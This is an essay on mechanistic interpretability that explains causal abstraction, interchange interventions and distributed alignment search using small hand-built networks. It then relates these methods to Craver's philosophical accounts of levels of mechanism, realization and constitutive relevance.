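# What it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm: parts of a mechanism or realized variables

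## How a network is tested against an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research on how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output. Researchers can read every number inside a network and still not know how it solves its task. They often propose an algorithm, a short series of steps a person can follow, and check whether the network implements it. To do this, they match the algorithm's variables to internal states of the network, change both in corresponding ways, and see whether the same results follow. The theory behind this check is causal abstraction.

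People can accept the results of such checks and still disagree about what they establish. The matched states may be working parts of the network, in which case the researcher has found a piece of its mechanism, much as a physiologist does by working out what a heart valve is for. Or the states may only realize the algorithm's variable, meaning that the variable appears in a more abstract description of the network but no part of the network corresponds to it. Which interpretation the results support depends largely on exactly how the test works.

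### Networks and algorithms in one format

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number called its activation. The input sets the activations of the first layer. Each later unit computes its activation by applying a simple function to a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

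A network and an algorithm can both be written as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. (Much of the literature calls this rule a "mechanism", a word that philosophers of science use for something else.) The network's variables are its activations, and its rules are the weighted sums. The algorithm's variables are its intermediate results.

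Psychologists have long used a task that makes a good example. They show a child or an animal two pairs of objects and ask whether both pairs show the same relation. Two circles and two squares count as a yes, because each pair matches. A circle with a square and a star with a triangle also count as a yes, because neither pair matches. Two circles next to a star with a triangle count as a no. The natural algorithm judges each pair first and then compares the two judgements. If every object is a 0 or a 1, the algorithm becomes a circuit of XNOR gates, where XNOR returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

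- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Other algorithms give the same answers. One evaluates the first pair in a separate step and does everything else in a single final step. Another copies the first object into a variable and does all the computation in the final step. All three solve the task perfectly, so a researcher can't tell from a network's answers alone which one it implements.

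### Swapping values between two runs

An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually by fixing its value, to see what else changes. If someone fixes B2 at 1, it stops depending on A3 and A4, and C always has the same value as B1.

The test relies on interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have had on a different input and then run the rest of the model as usual. The original input is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) built its method around this operation and illustrated it with addition. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. It returns 6 on the base (1, 2, 3) and 15 on the source (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's, 9, makes the algorithm return 9 + 3 = 12, which neither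 input gives by itself. If a network also outputs 12 after the same swap at some location in its hidden layers, that is evidence that the location holds the intermediate sum and that the network uses it.

Researchers first write a candidate algorithm as a causal model, then search for an alignment between its variables and locations in the network, and finally run interchange interventions to test whether the alignment holds. In their first application of this method, Geiger and colleagues studied two networks on a hard set of logical inference problems. The one built on the language model BERT answered 88% correctly and matched parts of the proposed algorithm, while a simpler network answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

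Swapping values takes more work than probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a small model to read a quantity off the activations. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses. The 2021 paper describes an adding network in which one hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds the third, but the output depends only on a further unit that holds the total. A probe would find both quantities without error, even though an interchange intervention on either unit would not change the output.

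Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every interchange intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, chose the weights of a small network by hand so that the XNOR circuit would fit it exactly. It has four input units, x1 to x4, then two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. The first hidden layer computes

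- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one unit in each pair can be above zero, and the sum of a pair is the distance between its two inputs. Write p = |x1 − x2| for h1 + h2, and q = |x3 − x4| for h3 + h4. The second hidden layer then holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, which gives |p − q|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

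output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 stands for C = 1, "same relation". Any positive output stands for C = 0.

| Input | First hidden layer | p | q | Output | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake, because the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would then wrongly give 1.98. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a longer treatment of the theory, describes a larger version of the same network, and its formula for the output subtracts both terms. For inputs of 0 and 1, the term |p − q| would be enough. The subtraction matters when inputs can take other values, because two unequal pairs may then differ by different amounts, and the answer should still be "same".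 The output then stays at 0 unless one difference is more than 199 times the other.

The alignment matches each A to its own input unit, C to the output unit, B1 to the pair h1 and h2, and B2 to the pair h3 and h4. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. The values of h1 and h2 translate to B1 = 1 if they are equal and to B1 = 0 otherwise. This translation loses information, because the hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B1 = 0, although the first object has the larger number in one case and the second object has it in the other.

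Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The first pair of hidden units holds (1, 0) on the source, while all four hidden units hold 0 on the base. The intervention puts (1, 0) into the first pair during the base run and leaves the second pair at (0, 0). The second hidden layer then computes (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which changes the network's answer from "same" to "different".

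The corresponding steps in the circuit give the same answer as the network. On the source input, B1 = XNOR(1, 0) = 0. On the base input, B1, B2 and C are all 1. Setting B1 to 0 in the base run changes C to XNOR(0, 1) = 0, which means "different".

The same swap can also change the answer in the other direction. With (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base, the network outputs 0.01 before the swap. Swapping in (1, 0) from the source makes p and q equal, so the output falls to 0 and the answer becomes "same". The circuit's answer again matches, since XNOR(0, 0) = 1. The effect of the first pair of hidden units on the answer depends on the second pair, just as the effect of B1 depends on B2.

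With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for swapping B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 for swapping both at once from two sources. The network matches the circuit on all of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. It matches because its output after a swap depends only on the values of p and q that the chosen inputs supply.

A different alignment of the same network does worse. Suppose a researcher matches B1 with h1 alone. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), then h1 is 0 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "same", while the circuit switches to "different". The two agree on 176 of the 256 combinations of base and source, an accuracy of 69%, even though the network still solves the task perfectly. The score therefore depends on the network, the algorithm and the alignment together, and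 a low score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong alignment.

### The formal condition

The general definition puts this in one equation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ be the function that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

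τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the algorithm. In the example above, running the network with (1, 0) in the first hidden pair gave 0.01, which translates to C = 0. Translating (1, 0) first gave B1 = 0, and running the circuit from there also gave C = 0.

The hand-built network meets a stricter condition, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate set of network variables. The definition goes back to work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in 2019. It allows some network variables, such as those in the second hidden layer here, to correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Writers on the subject call the algorithm the high-level model and the network the low-level one. "High" means only that the description leaves out more detail.

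The accuracy score is a weaker test than the definition in two ways. First, interchange interventions only put the network into states that some real input produces, so the score doesn't measure how the network would behave if someone set h1 and h2 to, say, 40 and 7. Second, the score compares only outputs, whereas the equation requires every matched variable to agree. In the extreme case of a network that always gives the same output, any algorithm that always gives that output will score 100%, whatever its intermediate steps.

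### When variables do not line up with units

Researchers who look inside trained networks seldom find anything as tidy as the hand-built example. Training tends to spread one piece of information over many units and to give one unit a share in many pieces of information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network even smaller than the one above. Its task is AND: answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

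- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and its answer is "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, and then computes V1 AND V2.

This test matches V1 with h1 and V2 with h2, takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swaps the first variable. In the algorithm, V1 becomes 1 and V2 is already 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer is "false", and the test fails because the two answers differ.

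It fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes the two. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, y1 and y2, that are exactly x1 and x2. The swap in these coordinates sets y1 to 1 and leaves y2 at 1. Rotating forward again then puts 0.60 and 1.28 into the hidden units. Their sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, and the answer is "true", as in the algorithm. With these coordinates, the network matches the algorithm on every swap. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure was spurious, caused by an arbitrary decision to treat single units as the candidates.

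A rotation is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a network's activations as new variables. Researchers then match some of these variables to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the term for any such function and prove that the test becomes trivial if the choice of function is unrestricted. *Parasite Features* (2026) defines it similarly, as an invertible function that researchers learn. If an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after an alignment map has re-expressed the activations, it is an "abstraction under translation" of the original network. The AND network needs this translation, but the hand-built XNOR network doesn't.

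### Learning the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of units, so distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by training. The researcher picks a layer, decides how many dimensions each variable should get, and uses the algorithm to generate training examples. Each example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. For every example, the procedure runs the network on the base and the sources and applies the current rotation to their hidden vectors. It copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and runs the remaining layers. It then measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.

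At first, researchers chose the number of dimensions per variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless distributed alignment search, which learns this number along with the rotation.

The first real test was the task of the two pairs. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three ReLU layers on it, using random vectors as objects, until it was perfect even on objects it had never met. They then ran the search for each of the three algorithms described earlier. The best accuracies were as follows, where guessing would score about 0.50:

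| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge both pairs, then compare | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Judge the first pair, then do the rest in one step | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The XNOR circuit fits the first layer perfectly. The near-perfect score in the second row is expected, because that algorithm is the same circuit without B2, and a network that implements the whole circuit should also match the shortened one. The algorithm that copies the first object scores at or barely above chance. Without rotation, the circuit fits the first layer much less well. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached 0.60, and the alignment to single units that lay closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation, so they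 somewhat overstate the fit.

A search this flexible might find structure where there is none, so the same team also ran it on networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. The search found nothing in networks with small hidden layers, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers of the input. The team took these results as evidence that the method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems fair for the small networks in their main experiment, but less so for very wide ones.

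They also tested what the matched dimensions contain. B1 is supposed to record whether two objects are equal, but a network could get the same results by storing both objects and comparing them later. So they trained a second rotation, within the dimensions matched to the first pair's relation, to look for the first object's identity. It scored between 0.50 and 0.51, so the network seems to store the relation there without the objects.

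The result was different for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as in "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the verdict. The algorithm matched the network perfectly, at 1.00, in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But a second rotation could split the entailment variable into the two separate words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. This showed that the network had stored the words themselves rather than a judgement about them, a distinction the perfect score did not reveal.

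The method is widely used on language models and can give a clear negative result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic at two stages of a model's post-training. A swap succeeded only if it changed the model's answer to exactly the one that the other carry would produce. On problems held back from the search, 1.6% of swaps succeeded at one stage and 12.5% at the other. This result counts against a carry variable in the places and the kind of coordinates searched, but the model may still store the carry elsewhere or in another form.

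Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from the successes. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues argue that passing the test establishes both what information a location encodes and what causal role it plays. After the experiment with the two pairs, Geiger and colleagues wrote that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to how language models handle pronouns, treats high accuracy as a general sign that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. But B1 corresponds to a set of directions across the whole first layer, not to any identifiable unit or group of units, and the researchers found those directions by searching for ones that made the swaps produce the right results. This raises the question of what they learn about a network when it passes the test.

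## Two kinds of level: parts within wholes, and properties realized by other properties

Researchers who match an algorithm to a network usually say that the algorithm is at a higher level. "Level" suggests a whole that contains smaller parts, as a heart contains valves. This relation does not obviously fit B1, the variable for whether the first two objects are equal, because nobody would look for hidden units inside a variable.

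The philosopher of science Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), argues that the word "level" has many legitimate uses and that people get confused when they don't distinguish them. He distinguishes the uses by asking what each one ranks, what relation puts one thing above another, and what puts two things on the same level. Levels of size, for example, rank objects by how large they are, and puffins and porcupines share a level because they are about the same size. The answers are less obvious for mechanisms and realization.

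| Use of "level" | What it ranks | What puts one above another | What puts two on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | Being larger | Similar size |
| Mechanism | Activities or properties of a whole and of its components | The lower is a relevant part of the higher | Only that neither is a part of the other, within one mechanism |
| Realization | Properties of one and the same thing | The higher cannot change unless the lower does | No general rule |

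### Levels of mechanism

Suppose that a system S does something, which Craver writes as S's ψ-ing, and that X, something within S, does something of its own, X's φ-ing. His definition is:

X's φ-ing is at a lower mechanistic level than S's ψ-ing if and only if X's φ-ing is a relevant spatiotemporal part of S's ψ-ing.

"Spatiotemporal" means that X takes up some of the space S takes up, or that X's activity fills some of the time S's activity lasts. This excludes looser senses of "part", as when we say that the integers are part of the real numbers.

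"Relevant" excludes parts that are inside the whole but contribute nothing to its activity. In Craver's example, Eric plays on a winning pool team. The contraction of his arm muscles contributes to his shot, which contributes to the win, but his hair contributes nothing. As a working definition, Craver takes a relevant part to be a necessary member of some set of parts that together suffice for the activity, even if another set could also have produced it. How experimenters can establish relevance is disputed.

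The definition ranks activities and properties because these are what scientists explain. For example, they explain how an elephant circulates its blood rather than the elephant itself. A component therefore does not need to be an object with a clear boundary. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, includes a piece of each cell and the gap between them. These count as one component because they work together to pass the signal.

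Craver's main example has four levels. At the top, an animal learns its way through a maze. One component of this learning is the activity of the hippocampus, a brain region that seems to form a map of the maze. Changes in the synapses between hippocampal cells, known as long-term potentiation, partly explain how the map forms. NMDA receptors, molecules at these synapses, contribute to those changes.

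These levels are local, meaning they exist only along a particular chain of parts within parts. The receptors are below the synaptic change because they contribute to it, but it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is above or below the filtering units of a kidney. Even "cells are at a lower level than organs" is wrong as a general claim, since a cell in the hippocampus contributes nothing to the kidney's work. Craver rejects Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's 1958 picture, which divided all of nature into six layers, from elementary particles to societies. On his account, scientists have to discover each mechanism's levels separately.

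He also separates mechanisms from aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. Mass is an aggregate property, so rearranging the cells of a hippocampus would not change its mass. But the hippocampus would no longer process information, because that depends on how its cells are organized.

### Levels of realization

On most accounts, realization relates two properties of the same object, and the object cannot differ in the higher-level property without also differing in the lower-level one. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience.

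Craver treats David Marr's levels as levels of realization. In 1982 Marr, who studied vision, distinguished between what a system computes and why (the computation), the steps by which it does so (the algorithm), and the physical machinery (the hardware). Craver thinks that the hardware realizes the algorithm and that the algorithm, in the right context, realizes the computation. All three accounts describe the same system as a whole. The hippocampus is a part of the brain because it is located within the brain and works with other regions as the animal learns. The algorithm is not a part of the computation in this sense, since it is not located within the computation, is not a stage of it, and does not work alongside other parts to bring it about.

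The phrase "in the right context" is needed because the same algorithm can realize subtraction in one setting and division in another. A device that only subtracts will divide if its user feeds it logarithms, because log 8 − log 2 = log 4. So Marr's top level can change while the two below it stay the same, unless the setting counts as part of what realizes the top level.

William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir, in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* (2015), treat Marr's three levels as perspectives that researchers need to understand a mechanism. The computational perspective concerns how the mechanism functions in its environment, which determines what the mechanism needs to compute. This reading gives the environment a larger role than Craver's does, but neither reading treats an algorithm as a part of a computation.

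Craver points out that an intervention cannot change a property of a whole without changing whatever realizes it. But when several lower states realize the same higher state, an intervention can switch between them without changing the higher one. In the hand-built XNOR network, changing B1 requires changing h1 or h2, but changing (h1, h2) from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves B1 at 0.

### Micro-realization and the word "constitute"

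Sometimes the lower property belongs to a collection of parts. Craver calls this micro-realization, in which the organized, interacting parts of a whole together realize a property of the whole. In his example, an early edition of the *Betty Crocker Cookbook* apparently explained that a microwave oven excites the molecules in soup, which rub together and heat the soup by friction. The philosopher Patricia Churchland objected that the motion of the molecules does not produce the heat, because the soup's temperature just is their average kinetic energy. Similarly, the coordinated movements of the heart's chambers together are the heartbeat, or at least realize it, rather than causing it.

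A level of realization looks much like a level of mechanism, since both involve a whole and its parts. A sceptic could argue that the two are the same, because the components of a mechanism realize what it does. Whether that is right depends on whether the parts are taken one at a time or all together. A kidney helps keep the body's fluids in balance, but the balance can change while that kidney works exactly as before. The balance therefore does not supervene on the single kidney, though it does supervene on the whole organized collection of parts, given the surrounding conditions.

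Philosophers have used the word "constitution" for both relations. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, used it for the relation between a mechanism and its components. In *Levels*, Craver explains in a footnote that his earlier usage did not match that of metaphysicians, and he now uses "componency" for the relation of a part to a whole and "constitution" for micro-realization. But he still calls the test for componency "constitutive relevance", the standard term in the debate, which uses the word in its older sense.

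In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says that parts compose wholes and that the properties of parts realize the properties of wholes. Realization in his sense always connects a whole with its parts, whereas Craver's use of the word also covers cases like Marr's, in which both properties belong to the whole system.

"Do the units constitute the variable?" is therefore two questions. One is whether each unit is a component of something whose state the variable describes. The other is whether the units' joint state realizes the variable. A "yes" to the first does not imply a "yes" to the second. For example, h1 is a component of the pair that matches B1, because it responds when the first object has the larger number. But h1 does not realize B1. It stays at 0 both when the two objects are equal and when the second object has the larger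 number, so B1 can change while h1 does not.

### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is how much detail a description keeps. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with methods for training networks. "Stochastic gradient descent" names a general method, "Adam" names a version with a particular schedule for updating the weights, and a full specification also gives the learning rate. All three describe the same procedure in different amounts of detail, and none describes a part of what another describes.

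Likewise, if the state of the hidden pair is (1, 0), a researcher can report both activations, only that the two objects differ by 1, or only that they differ. Each report leaves out more than the one before, but all of them are about the same two units. Descriptions can also vary in detail without any change in which properties realize which. Omitting the second hidden layer makes a description of the network more abstract, but it does not pick out a new property of the network.

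Conversely, describing a smaller part does not require more detail. "h1 is above zero" describes one unit without giving its exact value, while a list of every activation describes the whole network exactly. Kuokkanen (2022), in *No computation without implementation?*, illustrates this independence by picturing each level of a mechanism as wide. Moving sideways within a level removes physical detail from the description, while moving down a level goes from a whole to its parts.

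Kuokkanen draws the picture to question Piccinini's view that a computational description is a physical description with the irrelevant detail removed. Calling a laptop "a Dell Latitude" leaves out its circuits and atoms, but the phrase still describes a physical object. Kuokkanen suspects that removing detail only ever produces sparser physical descriptions and never a mathematical one. If that is right, getting from "at least one of these units is above zero" to "the objects differ" requires more than removing detail. In causal abstraction, the translation τ supplies this further step by mapping activations to values of B1.

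Abstraction and realization are easy to confuse because they often occur together. "The objects differ" is a less detailed description than "(1, 0)", and it also names a property that (1, 0) realizes. But abstraction is a relation between the two descriptions and depends on what a researcher chose to leave out, while realization is a relation between two properties of the pair and would hold even if nobody had described them.

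### Three relations in one network

In the hand-built network, "higher" and "lower" can refer to three different relations at once.

The unit h1 is part of the pair, and it responds only when the first number is larger, while the pair responds to any difference between the first two objects. If a researcher fixes h1 at 0 and runs the network on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the pair holds (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). The output falls from 0.01 to 0, and the network wrongly answers "same". So h1 is a relevant part of what the pair does. By Craver's standards, though, the pair is close to an aggregate. The distance p is just h1 + h2, the two units aren't connected to each other, and the next layer gives them identical weights, so swapping their values changes nothing downstream.

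The pair's joint state realizes B1. The same pair has both properties, holding (1, 0) and holding unequal values, so this relation is not between a larger thing and a smaller one. Geiger and colleagues describe the second pair in a way that fits this relation. They write that its two units "together" represent sameness, which neither unit does by itself.

The pair also contributes to the whole network's task of comparing two relations. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the first hidden layer holds (1, 0, 1, 0) and the correct answer is "same". If someone exchanges the values of h2 and h3, the layer holds (1, 1, 0, 0). Then p is 2, q is 0, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as "different". Exchanging values between pairs can therefore destroy the comparison, although exchanging them within a pair is harmless. Because the comparison depends so heavily on this organization, the network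 as a whole is a mechanism in Craver's sense, and the pair is a plausible component of it.

"What the network does" can mean the whole process from input to answer, or only the answer. Craver makes the same distinction for long-term potentiation. The opening of the NMDA receptors is a cause of the product, the strengthened synapse, but it is not a cause of the strengthening process, because it is a stage in that process. Similarly, the state of the hidden pair is a cause of the output unit's value and a component of the comparison that runs from the four inputs to that value. The arrow from B1 to C in the circuit stands for the causal relation and does not mean that B1 is part of C.

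B1 therefore has a place in both hierarchies. It is above the activations of h1 and h2 because their joint state realizes it. Craver's levels of mechanism rank properties as well as activities, and B1 is a property of the pair. If the pair contributes to the comparison by having that property, then B1 is also below the activity of the whole network. A researcher can consistently call B1 a "high-level variable" and treat it as belonging to a component, as long as the first claim is about levels of realization and the second is about levels of mechanism.

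The hand-built network makes this easy because each pair has its own units. In the AND network, whose weights mix the two inputs, V1 and V2 each depend on the same two hidden units. The joint state of those units still clearly realizes both variables, but no unit or group of units belongs to V1 and not to V2, so it is much less clear which part of the network, if any, has V1 as its property.

### Objections to talk of levels

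Some philosophers would prefer to do without levels altogether. Their objections don't all apply equally to networks, and several are against views that Craver also rejects.

His account seems weakest in what it says about things on the same level. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, derives an odd result from the rule that two components share a level if neither is a part of the other. In the hand-built network, the two hidden pairs share a level. So do h1 and the second pair, since neither contains the other. But h1 is a component of the first pair and so must be below it. Two things can therefore each share a level with a third without sharing one with each other, which is impossible for storeys in a building. One could try to repair the rule by counting only direct components, those that are not parts of any other component. But then h1 and h3 would not share a level, although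 they do the same job in their respective pairs.

Eronen concludes that biologists can replace levels with two simpler notions, composition (what is part of what) and scale (how large or how fast something is). He adds that neuroscientists seldom talk about levels anyway. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in under 3.5% of the papers in *The Journal of Neuroscience* over ten years. Potochnik and McGill also recommend scale in place of universal, discrete levels in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (2012), mainly with ecology in mind.

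Craver accepts the odd result in *Mechanisms and Emergence* (2015), where he replies to Denis Martin's request for a positive account of what it is to be "at" a level. He says that being at the same level means no more than not being at different levels, and that the metaphor fails when people apply it to things that are not related as part and whole. He also allows that there may be several equally correct ways to draw a mechanism's boundaries, and hence no single right number of levels. He and Eronen then disagree about little except whether to keep the word "level". Eronen's argument does not affect componency, which is the notion that matters for the question about networks.

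Martin suggested that things share a level when the same instruments or procedures can detect them. Craver agrees that available instruments influence where scientists locate a level. He objects to Martin's further idea that properties come into existence through measurement, since new levels would then appear whenever someone built a new instrument. The objection also applies to distributed alignment search. If Craver is right, learning a rotation cannot make a direction into a level of the network, because the search does not determine whether the direction has the relevant role.

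Mariam Thalos's *Without Hierarchy* (2013) makes a more radical proposal, opposing the principle that all the real action in the universe happens at the smallest scales. According to Amit Hagar's review, also titled *Without Hierarchy*, Thalos holds that the things studied by the various sciences do not derive from those of physics and are not arranged in levels. She argues in part that the behaviour of bulk matter often depends little on its microscopic make-up, so a few large-scale variables explain it better than any account of particles.

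Hagar is unconvinced, holding that the success of a simpler description reflects a choice of resolution and does not settle what exists. A physicist can describe a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume, but without the molecules there would be no gas. The same caution applies to B1. One variable predicts the network's answers as well as two activations do, which shows which details matter but does not show that the network contains anything besides the units.

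Craver lists Thalos among the eliminativists, who want to abandon talk of levels, and thinks they have about as much chance of success as people who want to abandon metaphors of weight. He grants that some uses of the word "level" distort the world, and concludes that each use should be judged separately. He is firmer about parts and wholes, because he cannot imagine neuroscience or biology without the idea that things have parts. This seems a fair answer to the general proposal, but it is a weaker answer to Thalos, since one can deny that the sciences form a hierarchy and still accept that things have parts.

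The remaining dispute is about causation between levels. Craver and Bechtel argue that a whole cannot act causally on its own components, because causes and effects must be distinct events and a whole is not distinct from its parts. In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis, speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. They analyze what scientists call top-down causation as an ordinary cause at one level combined with a relation of part to whole. For example, light that strikes the eye sets the eye working, which includes the working of its receptor cells, but the eye's working is not a further cause acting on those cells.

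Ramy Amin disagrees in *The Philosopher's Error*. He relies on Lauren Ross's notion of a causal constraint, which shapes a process without setting it off, as a riverbank shapes a river's flow. His main example is the structural connectome, the brain's physical wiring. Weninger and colleagues compared a model of the real wiring with a randomized version that kept some of its overall statistics, and calculated how much energy each would need to move between patterns of brain activity. The real wiring needed less, especially to reach statistically rare patterns. Amin infers that a higher-level structure causally constrains the lower-level mechanisms that make it up.

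The case has trouble meeting Amin's own condition that a constraint be external to the process it limits, because a whole is not external to its parts. If the wiring is external to the activity, the example shows causation between two distinct things, which Craver and Bechtel allow. If the wiring is instead the mechanism's organization, Craver already counts it among the things that make up the whole. The weights of a neural network similarly fix how each activation affects the next layer, and changing them changes what the network does, but they are not an action of the whole network on its units.

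Amin also reports a more moderate position from the philosopher James Woodward, who agrees that wholes do not cause changes in their parts but thinks that a variable describing a whole can cause a variable describing a part. For example, the voltage across an entire cell membrane affects the channels within that membrane after a very short delay. Since causal abstraction describes systems in terms of variables, this version could matter for networks that feed their later states back into earlier ones. The hand-built network's output never feeds back into h1 or h2, so its match with the circuit holds whichever side is right about downward causation.

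## The case that the matched units are parts of a mechanism

The main argument that a successful match identifies components is that researchers who match an algorithm to a network test its hidden units in nearly the same way that biologists test the parts of an animal. To find out which parts belong to a given mechanism, biologists interfere with a part to see what happens to the whole, and they also set the whole going and observe how the part changes.

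### Changing the part and engaging the whole

Craver turned the biologists' practice into a criterion he called mutual manipulability in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. It tests for constitutive relevance, which separates components from things that merely lie inside the whole. A part passes if some change to what it does changes what the whole does, and some change to what the whole does changes what the part does.

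*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the criterion with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away from a touch on the head. Three kinds of experiment help show whether the sensory neuron ALML is a component of this response. Each has a counterpart in the hand-built XNOR network, with the first pair of hidden units, h1 and h2, in place of the neuron.

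| Experiment | Worm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Disable the neuron and touch the head; the worm fails to reverse | Run (1, 0, 0, 0) but put (0, 0) into the pair; the output falls from 0.01 to 0 |
| Excite the part | Stimulate the neuron with a current; the worm reverses | Run (0, 0, 0, 0) but put (1, 0) into the pair; the output rises from 0 to 0.01 |
| Engage the whole | Touch the head; the neuron fires as the worm reverses | Run (1, 0, 0, 0); the pair takes the value (1, 0) and the output is 0.01 |

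Inhibiting and exciting the pair are both interchange interventions, since the new values come from a run on another input. Changing the pair in this way changes the network's answer, which is one half of mutual manipulability. Running the network on varied inputs and recording the pair provides the other half. Across all 16 inputs, the pair holds (0, 0) on eight, (1, 0) on four and (0, 1) on four, depending on the first two objects.

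An interchange intervention always includes an ordinary run, because the researcher must run the network on the source input to get the value to copy. Simpler methods usually provide either observations of ordinary runs or results of interventions, but not both. Probing uses only ordinary runs. Silencing a unit shows that the network depends on it, but not what normally activates it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares such piecemeal interference to knocking out a gene in an animal.

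Craver stressed in 2007 that his criterion relates a component to the behaviour of the whole mechanism, not a property to what it supervenes on. For the network, the criterion therefore relates the pair to the comparison of the two relations, not to B1, which the pair's state realizes.

### Components as what lies between input and output

The original criterion has a logical problem. Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward, who held that an ideal intervention on a cause may change the effect only through that cause. But nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do. An experimenter who changes the whole therefore changes a part directly, not as an effect of the change in the whole.

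Michael Baumgartner pressed this objection in papers with Alexander Gebharter (2016) and Lorenzo Casini (2017). *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so the objection must be flawed. Scientists do perform these experiments, but that doesn't settle what the experiments test.

Craver and colleagues (2021) answer by treating a mechanism as a process with a starting condition and an end condition. Touching the worm's head then brings about the starting condition rather than intervening on the whole response. The starting condition causes the neuron to fire, and the firing helps cause the backward movement. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal link, and together they show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the movement. On the revised view, this is what makes the neuron a component. Harinen (2014)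 had already proposed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, and accepted the surprising consequence that many relations between mechanistic levels are causal.

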